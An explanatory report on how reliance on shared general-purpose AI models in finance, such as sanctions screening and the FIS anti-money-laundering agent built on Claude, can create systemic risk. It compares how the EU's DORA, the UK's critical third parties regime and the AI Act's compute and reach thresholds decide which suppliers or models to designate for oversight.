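# When a Shared AI Model Becomes Systemic Infrastructure: Measuring Dependence and Setting Thresholds for Designation

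## How a shared AI model can become infrastructure

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of work, from summarising a contract to checking a name against a list. A few companies develop the most capable models, and other companies can build them into their own products. Banks, hospitals and public bodies now use these models for important tasks, often through software bought from another company. When many organisations rely on the same model for the same task, it begins to resemble a power grid or a payment network, because one fault can affect all of them at once. Regulators then have to decide how to measure that dependence and when to place the model or its developer under direct oversight.

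Payment screening shows how such dependence could arise. Banks may not process payments for people or companies under sanctions, so their software compares the names and addresses in payment messages with published lists. Older software uses "fuzzy matching", which scores how closely two strings of characters resemble each other. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve Board, tested whether language models, which are general-purpose models that work with text, do better. They ran each model through 2,756 comparisons built from the US sanctions lists. On average, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and detected 11% more true matches. They were also more than ten thousand times slower, so for payments Allen and Hatfield expect tiered systems, in which faster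 matching settles the easy cases and a language model handles the doubtful ones.

Suppose a dozen vendors sell screening products of this kind, and all of them send their doubtful cases to one company's model. A bank shopping for software would see a competitive market. Its contract would name the vendor but might not mention the shared model.

A real product in a related line of work has the same structure as that hypothetical case. In May, FIS (2026), a US company whose software keeps transaction, deposit and credit records for thousands of financial institutions, announced an agent for money-laundering investigations. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude models. When a case opens, it gathers evidence from the bank's systems, compares the activity with known laundering patterns and sends the riskiest cases to an investigator, who makes every decision. FIS plans further agents on Claude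 for credit decisions, customer onboarding and fraud prevention. In October it opened the investigations agent to all US banks, including those that are not its clients, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026). Because FIS holds the client relationships, a bank can come to rely on Anthropic without dealing with it. This is indirect dependence, meaning reliance on a supplier's supplier.

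### Providers, vendors and the layers beneath them

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It treats the model as a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Several companies may therefore be involved in bringing a model to the people who rely on it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts these companies into providers (who develop a model and offer it to others), fine-tuners (who adapt it), integrators (who build it into a product) and deployers (who use the product). In the FIS case, Anthropic is the provider, FIS is the integrator and each bank is a deployer.

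Customers often use a model through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a request over a network to computers that the provider or a cloud company runs, and the model sends back an answer. Because the customer never holds a copy of the model, the provider can alter it, slow it down or cut off access. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it on their own premises. These users don't rely on the developer from day to day, but they have to buy machines and find people to maintain them.

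The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the AI supply chain into five layers: specialised chips, which do the calculations; cloud services, which rent out the use of chips housed in data centres; training data, from which models learn; the models themselves; and the applications that people see. The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found that chips were the most concentrated layer and that cloud services were also concentrated among a few companies.

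These layers complicate any count of providers. Allen and Hatfield tested models from four developers (Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI and Amazon) and reached all of them through one Amazon cloud service. A bank that did the same could switch among four models and still lose them all if that service failed. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, found Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet in most or all of the five layers, while OpenAI and Anthropic were at the frontier of model development but had little outside business in chips or cloud. A model provider like these two can go offline because of a fault in a data centre it does not control.

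### Three ways one model can harm many users

An outage is the simplest case. If the model in the screening example becomes unavailable, all twelve products lose their second tier in the same minute, and each bank must hold its doubtful payments, release them unchecked or go back to fuzzy matching and human reviewers. Allen and Hatfield's test found a 92% cut in false alarms, which means the old method raised about twelve for every one the model raised. The test relied heavily on difficult names and addresses, so the ratio in a live system would differ, but a bank that had cut its review staff because of the model would face a long queue.

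Investigation work carries the same risk. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its AI agents halve the time needed to research alerts (Crosman, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, 2026). FIS and Amalgamated Bank, one of the first banks to work with the FIS agent, project a cut of about 98% (PYMNTS, *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work*, 2026). If that projection holds, the same caseload would take about fifty times as many hours without the agent. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, a paper from Oxford's computer science department, Shelby (2026) argues that a manual fallback described in a bank's documents is real only if the bank staffs and practises it.

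A provider can also withdraw or change a model. Even if a withdrawal comes with notice, every customer needs a replacement at the same time, and the remaining providers already limit how many requests each customer may send. The harm from a change can be harder to notice. In Allen and Hatfield's tests, the models scored each pair of names from 0 to 100, and a bank using such scores would review payments that scored above a chosen cut-off. If a new version scored the same pairs ten points lower and the bank didn't move the cut-off, more sanctioned names would pass. Answers would still arrive on time and in the right format. Shelby calls this silent degradation and points out that monitoring designed to catch outages would report the service as healthy.

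The remaining danger exists even when the model has no fault and does not change. Suppose a sanctioned company alters its name in a way that the model does not flag. If banks used different screening software, some would probably stop the payment, but if every bank sends doubtful cases to the same model, the company may need to find the gap only once. This is an example of correlated failure, in which several systems fail together, or on the same inputs, more often than they would by chance. Vendors give the shared model different instructions and add their own data, so its mistakes may differ between banks, but how much protection this gives is uncertain. Allen and Hatfield tried three styles of instruction and found negligible differences in accuracy, but similar accuracy does not show whether the errors fell on the same names.

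A standby provider can help with an outage or a withdrawal. It does nothing about an error that no one has noticed.

### Why market share is a poor guide

Market share measures customers, contracts or revenue. A regulator could know all three for every provider and still not know what would stop working if one of the models became unavailable.

The Financial Stability Board looks instead at criticality, concentration and substitutability. A service is critical to a financial firm if its failure could significantly impair the firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations. Concentration is the extent to which firms rely on one provider or a few. Substitutability is how quickly a user can switch providers and how much quality is lost in the switch. The Board thinks these factors are not necessarily systemic risks on their own, but together they can make the failure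 of a single service a systemic risk.

A shared AI model endangers the whole system when critical use, concentration and poor substitutability coincide. If one is missing, the harm is limited. If every bank uses the same irreplaceable model, but only for work that can wait a week, an outage is a nuisance. If the work is critical and replacement is slow, but each bank has a different provider, a failure disrupts only one bank. If all the banks use one provider for critical work but can switch to another within the hour, the disruption ends before it spreads.

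An assistant that drafts letters and emails at every large bank would have a very large market share. Anthropic already says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 are its customers, and Barclays processes about 120,000 client emails a day with Claude, PYMNTS reports. But if a drafting assistant fails, people can write their own emails, though more slowly. Another provider might have only one customer, a vendor that builds the provider's small model into the software that clears payments between banks. That provider might appear in no ranking of AI companies, but if its model failed and the software could not run without it, wages and supplier payments would stop at every bank the vendor serves.

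The payments model is hypothetical, but vendors of this kind exist. FIS says that it operates systems that clear payments and run core banking for thousands of institutions. The same statement describes using an Anthropic model to help secure its code, which is very different from letting a model clear payments. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board described the use of generative AI for critical functions as apparently limited. The FIS agent comes closer to critical use, because banks have a legal duty to look for money laundering and the Board's definition of a critical service covers key legal obligations.

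Criticality can also change while the product stays the same. Shelby describes a firm that uses a customer-service assistant but keeps a staffed contact centre. The assistant is important, but the firm can manage without it, so Shelby classes the dependence as "degradable". If the firm then cuts the contact centre to save money, it loses that fallback. In Shelby's contrasting example, a payments firm replaces its rule-based transaction monitoring with a machine-learning model and scraps the old rules. The dependence becomes "irreducible" because the firm can't go back to the old system.

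Shelby would also treat a provider as a candidate for designation if it supports several uses that would all fail together, even if none is critical on its own. These might be a customer-service assistant, several office tools and the reading of documents for new accounts. Under a test that looks for critical use, however, the provider would qualify only if the combined loss interrupted something critical, for instance because the same few employees would have to cover every gap at once.

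### Designation, and how a rule can trigger it

Designation is a formal decision that places a named provider or model under additional duties or direct oversight. The UK Treasury, for example, can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. By early December 2026, the Treasury had designated nine suppliers. The EU's first list under its own financial rules included 19.

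A law can designate providers by numerical threshold, rebuttable presumption or judgement. Suppose regulators measure, for each model provider, the share of all banking assets held by banks whose critical functions depend on it, and set a line at 10%. Under a numerical threshold, a provider at 10.1% is designated and one at 9.9% is not, with no room for argument. The result is predictable, but a provider can arrange its business to stay just below the line. Under a rebuttable presumption, the provider at 10.1% is designated unless it proves that it should not be, perhaps by showing that its customers could switch within an hour. Under a judgement, the authority weighs the share along with everything else it knows. It might designate a provider at 4% because it has no substitute, yet leave out one at 30% that is easy to replace. Judgement suits awkward cases better, but it takes longer, and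 the authority has to gather the evidence and defend its reasons.

The AI Act's *Article 51* mixes these methods. It creates an upper tier, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The provider may argue that its model's particular characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether the argument holds, as the consultancy EY (2025) explains. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the tier if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

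A count of training operations does not show who uses a model or for what. The AI Act's recitals allow thresholds to take account of the number of users a model may affect, and the European Commission accepts that some models below the compute threshold may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. Even so, the Act's concept of "systemic" starts from what a model can do, whereas the concept in the Financial Stability Board's work starts from what would stop without the service. The drafting assistant could easily be systemic in the Act's sense but not in the Board's, and the payments model could be systemic only in the Board's.

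These differences lead to four positions. The first is to designate providers by dependence and directly oversee any that critical functions cannot do without, even if their models are modest. The second is to designate by capability and reach, with extra duties for the most powerful or most widely used models, regardless of how customers use them. The third is to leave the duties with buyers. Its supporters argue that a bank or hospital knows best which of its uses matter and can prepare its own fallback. The fourth is to limit dependence directly, so that fewer providers become hard to replace, through measures of the kind Frost and colleagues recommend, such as common technical standards, the use of several clouds and stronger competition policy.

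## The case for designating suppliers by the dependence of financial firms

A bank that buys a technology service can examine the supplier, negotiate the contract and prepare a fallback. But it usually cannot see how many other banks use the same supplier, and it has little reason to spend money protecting them. The risk that banks share may therefore go unmanaged, even if each bank manages its own risk well. Supporters of designation by dependence want a public authority to manage this shared risk, with direct powers over any supplier whose failure would affect many financial firms at once.

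The duties that EU law places on individual buyers don't close this gap. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the EU's law on technology risk in finance (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554*, 2022). Article 29 requires a financial firm, before it signs a contract for an important service, to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm would then have several such contracts with that supplier or with companies closely connected to it. Because both points concern the firm's own contracts, a thousand banks could each be satisfied on both and still all depend on one supplier.

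Exit plans have a similar weakness. DORA requires firms to identify alternatives for their most important services and to plan how they would switch to them. Such a plan might work if one bank moved alone, but if the supplier failed, all its customers would turn to the alternatives at once. No bank can test for that because it does not know the other banks' plans.

Buyers also have limited bargaining power. In the recitals, which precede the articles of an EU law and give the reasons for them, the legislators describe financial firms that struggle to negotiate suitable terms or to enforce the audit rights in their contracts. Many contracts give the buyer no adequate way to monitor subcontractors. An authority with legal powers of inspection does not have to bargain for access, and it can inspect once on behalf of everyone. The legislators argued that separate audits by many national authorities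 would burden suppliers without giving any supervisor a complete picture.

The UK reached the same view through its work on cloud computing. The Financial Policy Committee, the part of the Bank of England that looks for threats to the whole financial system, began monitoring reliance on shared suppliers in 2017. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) reports that in 2021 the Committee concluded that growing reliance on a few cloud companies and other critical providers could make the system less stable unless regulators gained more direct oversight. A cloud outage in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms, and *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites it as evidence of how deep the dependence goes. The outage is good evidence that firms share a point of failure, but it does not show whether an overseer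 would have prevented it.

Neither regime relieves buyers of their own duties. DORA's recitals state that oversight of suppliers does not replace a firm's management of its own technology risk, and the UK authorities take the same position. The case for designation is that no buyer, however careful, can see all of the risk, so someone else needs to oversee the part that buyers all miss.

This reasoning applies to AI models as well as to cloud computing. DORA covers suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT) services, which it defines broadly as digital and data services provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis. A developer that provides its model to a bank through an API fits that description, but one that publishes its model's weights and has no further dealings with the users probably doesn't.

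### How the EU selects critical suppliers

The EU has about 22,000 financial firms. Those that DORA covers must keep a register of information, which records their ICT service contracts in a standard format. Each year national supervisors send reports drawn from these registers to the Oversight Forum, a committee of senior officials from EU and national financial authorities. The Forum recommends which suppliers to designate. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which are responsible for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities and markets, then decide jointly.

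Article 31 sets four criteria, and the authorities must take account of all of them:

- the effect that a large-scale failure of the supplier would have on financial services, given the number and total assets of the firms it serves;
- the importance of those firms to the financial system, and how far other firms depend on them;
- the firms' reliance on the supplier for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors;
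- the difficulty of replacing the supplier, either because few real alternatives exist or because moving data and work elsewhere would be costly, slow or risky.

The list covers the Financial Stability Board's three factors (criticality, concentration and substitutability) and adds the importance of the customers. Under DORA, a "critical or important function" is one whose failure would materially impair a firm's finances, services or compliance with financial law.

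The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these criteria into a two-step test that starts with a numerical screen. Some of the screen's measures apply to one category of financial firm at a time, such as banks, insurers or payment institutions. Others count "systemic" firms, those whose failure could damage the wider financial system. Among banks, the regulation distinguishes global systemically important institutions from "other" systemically important institutions, which matter mainly to a particular country or to the EU.

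| What the authorities measure | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| Share of the firms in a category whose critical or important functions the supplier supports | At least 10% |
| Share of that category's total assets held by those firms | At least 10% |
| Systemic banks that use the supplier for critical or important functions | One global institution, or three other systemically important institutions, or one of the latter with an official importance score above 3,000 |
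| Systemic firms other than banks that use it for such functions | One central securities depository, central counterparty, trading venue or trade repository, or three systemic firms of other kinds |
| Difficulty of replacement | At least 10% of the firms in a category have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or at least 10% would find it highly difficult to move |

The regulation requires a supplier to meet every condition in the table. A supplier whose only customers are the few biggest banks may fail the screen because it serves too small a share of firms, even if those banks hold most of the sector's assets. A supplier with a strong position in banking also needs systemic customers of other kinds, such as a clearing house or a stock exchange.

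The condition on replacement can be stricter than the 10% figure suggests, because the share is of all firms in the category rather than of the supplier's customers. Suppose a supplier supports critical functions at 120 firms in a category of 1,000. At least 100 of those 120 must lack an alternative or find it highly difficult to move. If the supplier served 500 firms, 100 would still be enough, or one customer in five. The regulation does not define "highly difficult", so the seemingly exact percentage depends on many separate opinions about what a move would involve.

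The calculations include only services that support critical or important functions, so an assistant that drafts emails would not count, however many banks used it. The criterion on critical functions has no separate cut-off because the Commission built it into all the other measures.

A supplier that passes the screen then faces a qualitative assessment. The authorities judge how severely the loss of its services would disrupt customers, how far the systemic firms among those customers depend on one another, and whether the service is critical to what the firms do. They also examine whether real alternatives exist and whether the supplier relies on the same subcontractors that support firms' critical functions. None of these criteria is numerical, so once a supplier passes the 10% thresholds, its designation depends on the authorities' judgement. If the assessment is positive, they must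 designate the supplier.

Before the authorities designate a supplier, they notify it of the outcome of the assessment. The supplier then has six weeks to submit a reasoned statement, after which the authorities may request more information within 30 days. Oversight must begin within a month of the notice of designation, and the supplier must tell its financial customers about the designation. A supplier based outside the EU must also set up a subsidiary there within 12 months. If it does not, financial firms in the EU may no longer use its services.

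DORA exempts several kinds of supplier from designation. Financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms are exempt because supervisors already oversee them. DORA also exempts companies that provide technology within their own corporate group, suppliers already subject to certain central-bank oversight, and suppliers that work in a single member state for firms active only there. A bank that built a model and sold access to other banks would therefore be exempt, however many banks came to depend on the model.

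A supplier missing from the list can also ask to join it by applying to one of the three authorities, which must decide within six months. A model provider might do this to show banks that it accepts scrutiny, although it would have to pay fees that cover the cost of its oversight.

### Suppliers behind suppliers

Many banks will use a model through another company's software, so the value of this approach for AI depends heavily on how it treats indirect dependence. In principle, DORA covers it, since Article 31 includes reliance through subcontractors. Under the Commission's recitals, the authorities should also assess subcontractors and designate them where appropriate. One of the qualitative tests concerns the service provided "ultimately" by the same supplier. On this reading, the authorities could designate a model provider because banks rely on it, even if those banks have never signed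 a contract with it.

The numerical screen is less clear about indirect supply. Its formulas count the financial firms a supplier serves but do not mention subcontracting, and the criterion that does mention it has no formula. If the authorities counted only direct contracts, a model provider that sold entirely through software vendors would fail the screen, and they would never begin the qualitative assessment. If they traced each service to its source, as the recitals suggest, they would need to know which model each vendor's product uses. They may use any available information as well as the registers, but they can identify the model only if someone has recorded it.

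The authorities can also reach a model provider by designating the vendor. They can then require the vendor to disclose the companies to which it has outsourced functions, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) on oversight sets out how designated suppliers must report their subcontracting. They can also recommend that a vendor refrain from a planned subcontract, but only if the subcontractor is outside the EU, the work concerns a critical or important function, and the authority sees a clear and serious risk to financial stability or to financial firms. These powers give the authorities some influence over a model provider through its customer, but no direct power to compel the provider.

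### The first EU list and the powers that follow

The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. They had first collected the registers, assessed suppliers with national supervisors and heard the suppliers' replies, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), published by ESMA, the securities and markets authority. The 19 critical ICT third-party providers (CTPPs) on the list include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg and FIS. Their services range from basic infrastructure to business software and data. None of the 19 mainly develops general-purpose models. DORA requires the authorities to update the list every year, so it can change as firms' registers change.

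FIS is especially relevant because its anti-money-laundering agent runs on Claude. If EU banks came to use the agent for critical work, the authorities could ask FIS about its reliance on Anthropic without designating Anthropic.

Each CTPP's Lead Overseer is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the customers with the largest combined assets. The Lead Overseer assesses how the CTPP manages the risks it may pose to financial firms, including the security, continuity and quality of its services, its testing, and its arrangements for customers who want to leave. It can demand documents, summon representatives to explain them and inspect premises. It can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities do not object. A US model provider with most of its staff and computers in the US could therefore refuse an inspection there, although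 the Lead Overseer would then reach its conclusions on the facts it had.

After an investigation or inspection, the Lead Overseer issues recommendations, which can cover security, updates, subcontracting, and contract terms that might create a single point of failure. It might recommend that a model provider give longer notice before withdrawing a model or changing one in a way that affects customers' results. The CTPP has 60 days to state that it will comply or explain why it won't. If the explanation is inadequate, the Lead Overseer makes the refusal public.

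DORA allows fines when a CTPP withholds information, obstructs an investigation or fails to report on the steps it has taken, but not for a refusal of this kind. The maximum fine is 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of non-compliance, for up to six months. A company with a yearly turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, would pay at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months. That is about 0.5% of its yearly turnover.

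Stronger pressure on suppliers has to come through their customers. Financial supervisors can order firms to take account of the risks that the Lead Overseer has identified. As a last resort, they can make firms suspend a service or end the contract, after considering whether this would endanger the firms' operations and giving them time to adjust.

### The UK test

In the UK, the Treasury (the finance ministry) decides which suppliers to designate, and the law sets no numerical threshold. Under section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, added in 2023, the Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party (CTP) only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. One service may meet this test alone, or several may meet it together.

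The Treasury must consider how material a supplier's services are to activities essential to the UK economy or to the financial system, and the number and type of financial firms the supplier serves. It may also consider how hard the supplier would be to replace, but it does not have to, whereas EU law makes difficulty of replacement a condition of designation.

The Act applies to anyone who provides services to "one or more" financial firms, so it covers a supplier with even a single customer in finance. It is less certain that the Act covers a model provider that sells only to software vendors. The Treasury must find that the threat comes from services provided to financial firms, and lawyers could argue about whether a model inside a vendor's product is such a service.

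In its published approach, HM Treasury expects to designate suppliers mainly on the recommendation of the financial regulators, though it can act without one. If it sees merit in a recommendation, it writes to the supplier, which usually has three months to respond. The Treasury generally decides within another three months. If it decides to designate the supplier, it does so through regulations that Parliament neither debates nor approves. *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes the process as more flexible than the EU's because the UK timings are indicative rather than fixed. The regulators can also recommend that the Treasury remove a designation.

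The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) share the work that follows. The Act requires them to coordinate, and each must consult the other two before using its powers. Each can make rules for CTPs, demand information, commission reports from outside experts and open investigations.

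Each regulator can also direct a CTP to do something or to stop doing it, which goes further than the EU's power to recommend. A CTP can challenge a direction before a tribunal. If it complies in good faith with a direction that a regulator gave to protect financial stability, it is immune from claims for damages.

Critical third parties must identify and manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They must comply with six fundamental rules, which the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares to the high-level principles for regulated financial firms. They must also submit a self-assessment and attend a review meeting every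 year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

The sanctions in this part of the Act for a CTP that breaks the rules are public censure and restrictions on its business with financial firms, up to a complete ban. A regulator may impose restrictions only if it is satisfied that they won't threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, so suppliers that are hard to replace are also hard to ban. The EU's power to make financial firms suspend their use of a service has the same problem. Against the most important suppliers, UK and EU regulators will have to rely mostly on inspection, publicity and, in the UK, directions.

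The Treasury announced its first four designations on 10 July 2026, and they took effect on 13 July. The companies were UK or regional subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November it named five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

BlackRock is an asset manager that also sells investment software to other firms. DORA's exemption for financial firms might keep such a supplier off the EU list, whereas the UK Act excludes only the Bank of England.

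### What a judgement gains and loses

The UK approach has an advantage when use of a technology is spreading quickly. The Treasury has to decide whether a failure "could" threaten the system, and it may act on whatever evidence it has. The EU authorities must wait until enough firms depend on a supplier and the data show it. Those data can date from the end of the previous year, so if many banks began using a model for critical work in the spring, the registers used for that year's assessment might show little of it.

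Designating by judgement can also cover a supplier with an unusual set of customers. A supplier that served only the five largest banks might serve too few firms to meet the EU's count, but the Treasury could still designate it because those banks are so important.

The drawback of the UK approach is that it sets no point at which the Treasury must act. The EU authorities have to designate a supplier that passes both steps of their test, whereas the Treasury "may" designate one that meets the UK condition. Section 312L does not require it to do so or to explain why it has left a company out. Banks and suppliers therefore have less idea of which companies will be designated next, and a minister who would rather not burden a valued technology company can put off designating it.

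The record so far gives some support to the worry about delay. The UK regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but had no CTP to apply to until July 2026. DORA began to apply in the same month, January 2025, and the EU had its list by November 2025. This is only one comparison, and the EU's numerical test may not explain its speed. The EU authorities had registers in a standard format to work from, whereas UK firms begin more detailed reporting on their suppliers only in 2027, according to Linklaters.

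The EU's published thresholds also provide less certainty than they appear to. A supplier knows how many financial customers it has, but it may not know which of them use it for a critical function or how hard it would be for them to leave. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, because firms send their registers to supervisors and do not publish them. The authorities also make a judgement after applying the thresholds. The thresholds are still useful because they require the authorities to look closely at every supplier that crosses them, including those the authorities might have preferred to ignore.

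### The dispute over AI companies

In the UK, the debate over delays in designation soon turned to AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, had already criticised the slow start. Lucy Rigby, then the minister responsible for financial services, told the committee that the first designations would come within a year, provided that the regulators made their recommendations, according to Financial Institutions News' *Treasury responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties*.

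In January 2026 the UK Treasury Committee published a report on AI in financial services. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*, the Committee called on the Treasury to designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of the year and said it was unclear why the Treasury had been so slow to use its powers. It also wanted the Financial Policy Committee to monitor progress and, if necessary, make a formal recommendation to the Treasury.

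The Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2026) published the government's reply on 16 April, along with those of the regulators. The Treasury promised less than the MPs had asked for. It was gathering evidence on possible designations and expected to make its initial decisions that year, according to the summary in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). This committed the Treasury to a timetable but did not require it to designate any AI company.

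In a letter titled *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England's deputy governor Breeden (2026) rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Computer Weekly reported that Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Select Committee, thought the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but was herself "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury".

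By July the Treasury was using language closer to the Committee's. Its plan for AI adoption in finance recommended faster work on the CTP regime, "including assessment of Key AI/Cloud Providers", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *HMT publishes financial services AI adoption plan* (2026). This was still short of what the MPs wanted, because an assessment can end in a decision not to designate. When the four cloud companies became CTPs that month, the Committee said that specific AI firms might need designation as well, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

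The Treasury made its initial decisions in 2026, as promised, and designated large cloud companies, which was part of what the Committee had sought. By early December it had not designated any company whose main business is developing models. This does not show that it judged such companies unimportant. The regulators may not have recommended any, an assessment may still be under way, or banks' critical use of the models may not yet have reached a level that could threaten the financial system.

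Some of the designated companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, develop their own AI models. But oversight covers only the systemic services that a designated company sells to financial firms, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. So regulators who inspect the cloud storage and computing that banks buy from Google do not gain general oversight of its Gemini models. Gemini would fall within their oversight only if they treated the service through which banks use it as systemic.

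In the letter confirming a supplier's designation, the Treasury identifies which of the supplier's services are material, and the regulators can revise that selection later. The FCA's public list of CTPs gives only company names and designation dates, so a bank that uses Gemini through Google Cloud cannot tell from the list whether anyone is overseeing the model.

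## The case for designating models by capability and reach

Designation under DORA has to wait until financial firms depend on a supplier, and by then its model may be hard to replace. Supporters of designation by capability want a regulator to act earlier, while the provider is still building the model and has no customers to disrupt. They also worry about harms that require no dependence. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network would be dangerous with a single user, and a regulator could not detect that danger from a register of contracts.

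A rule aimed at the model would also avoid DORA's trouble with indirect supply, because a regulator could examine the model at its source without first tracing it through vendors' products.

To act early, a regulator needs a measure it can use before a model has customers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable one available because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, the developer can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. A developer has to reserve thousands of chips before a large training run, so it can estimate the total compute in advance, and any cloud company that rents out the chips has its own records.

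*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that training compute rises with cost. A high threshold therefore falls mainly on companies that can afford to comply.

### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition also refers to spread "at scale across the value chain", which here means the companies and products that build on a model.

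Under this definition, reach can make a risk significant, but the risk must still come from advanced capabilities. Outages fit the definition poorly because any model can go offline, not only the most capable ones.

Recital 111 of the Act gives reach a larger role. Under its wording, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". A recital helps interpret an article but cannot override it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, concludes that the Commission could lawfully take reach into account. A provider designated for reach alone could still argue that its model poses no risk of the kind Article 3 describes, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the point.

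### Two routes into the upper tier

A model enters the AI Act's upper tier automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or of learning that its model will meet it. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the notice may fall due before training is complete. Erben and colleagues suggest giving notice in the last days before the main training run, when the developer has settled the design and committed the chips.

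The provider may argue against classification when it submits the notice. A provider that notifies before training has no model to test, so it can do little more than compare its plans with existing models.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. If the Commission designates a model under the second route, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

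For the second route, the Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

| Criterion | What the Commission considers |
|---|---|
| (a) Size | The number of parameters, the values that training adjusts |
| (b) Data | The quality or size of the training data |
| (c) Compute | Operations used in training, or estimates of its cost, duration or energy use |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Whether the model handles text, images or special material such as biological sequences |
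| (e) Tested abilities | Benchmark results, tasks it can do without more training, capacity to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools |
| (f) Reach | Impact on the internal market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU |
| (g) End users | The number of registered end users |

The first five criteria describe the model, and the last two count its users. None of them covers what the users do with the model or how quickly they could replace it.

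The presumption at 10,000 business users is also weaker than the one based on compute, because a model that meets it enters the tier only if the Commission weighs all the criteria and decides to designate it. As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 the Commission had not designated any model because of its reach.

The user count in Annex XIII can also be a misleading measure of dependence. It covers businesses to which the provider has "made available" the model, so a company that opened an account and never used it might count. A software vendor with an account might count only once, even if it built the model into products for thousands of banks. A provider that sold only to finance would need accounts at nearly half of the EU's financial firms to reach the threshold of 10,000.

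### A model just above the compute line

Erben and colleagues make a rough estimate of training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, which are words or parts of words. They use six because, for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

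Suppose a model has 120 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations

The model is 8% above the threshold. If the developer used 10% less text, the total would be 9.7 × 10²⁴, and the presumption would not apply.

The developer can check the figure against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the training time and the share of top speed the chips achieve in practice. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training usually achieves between 20% and 60% of that speed. At 40%, a cluster of 5,000 H100s would need about 62 days to train the model in the example.

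Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both estimates, because a large gap between them could reveal false reporting. Honest estimates can still differ by a factor of two. A difference that large could decide whether the model in the example is designated, but it would not change the result for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which the short formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

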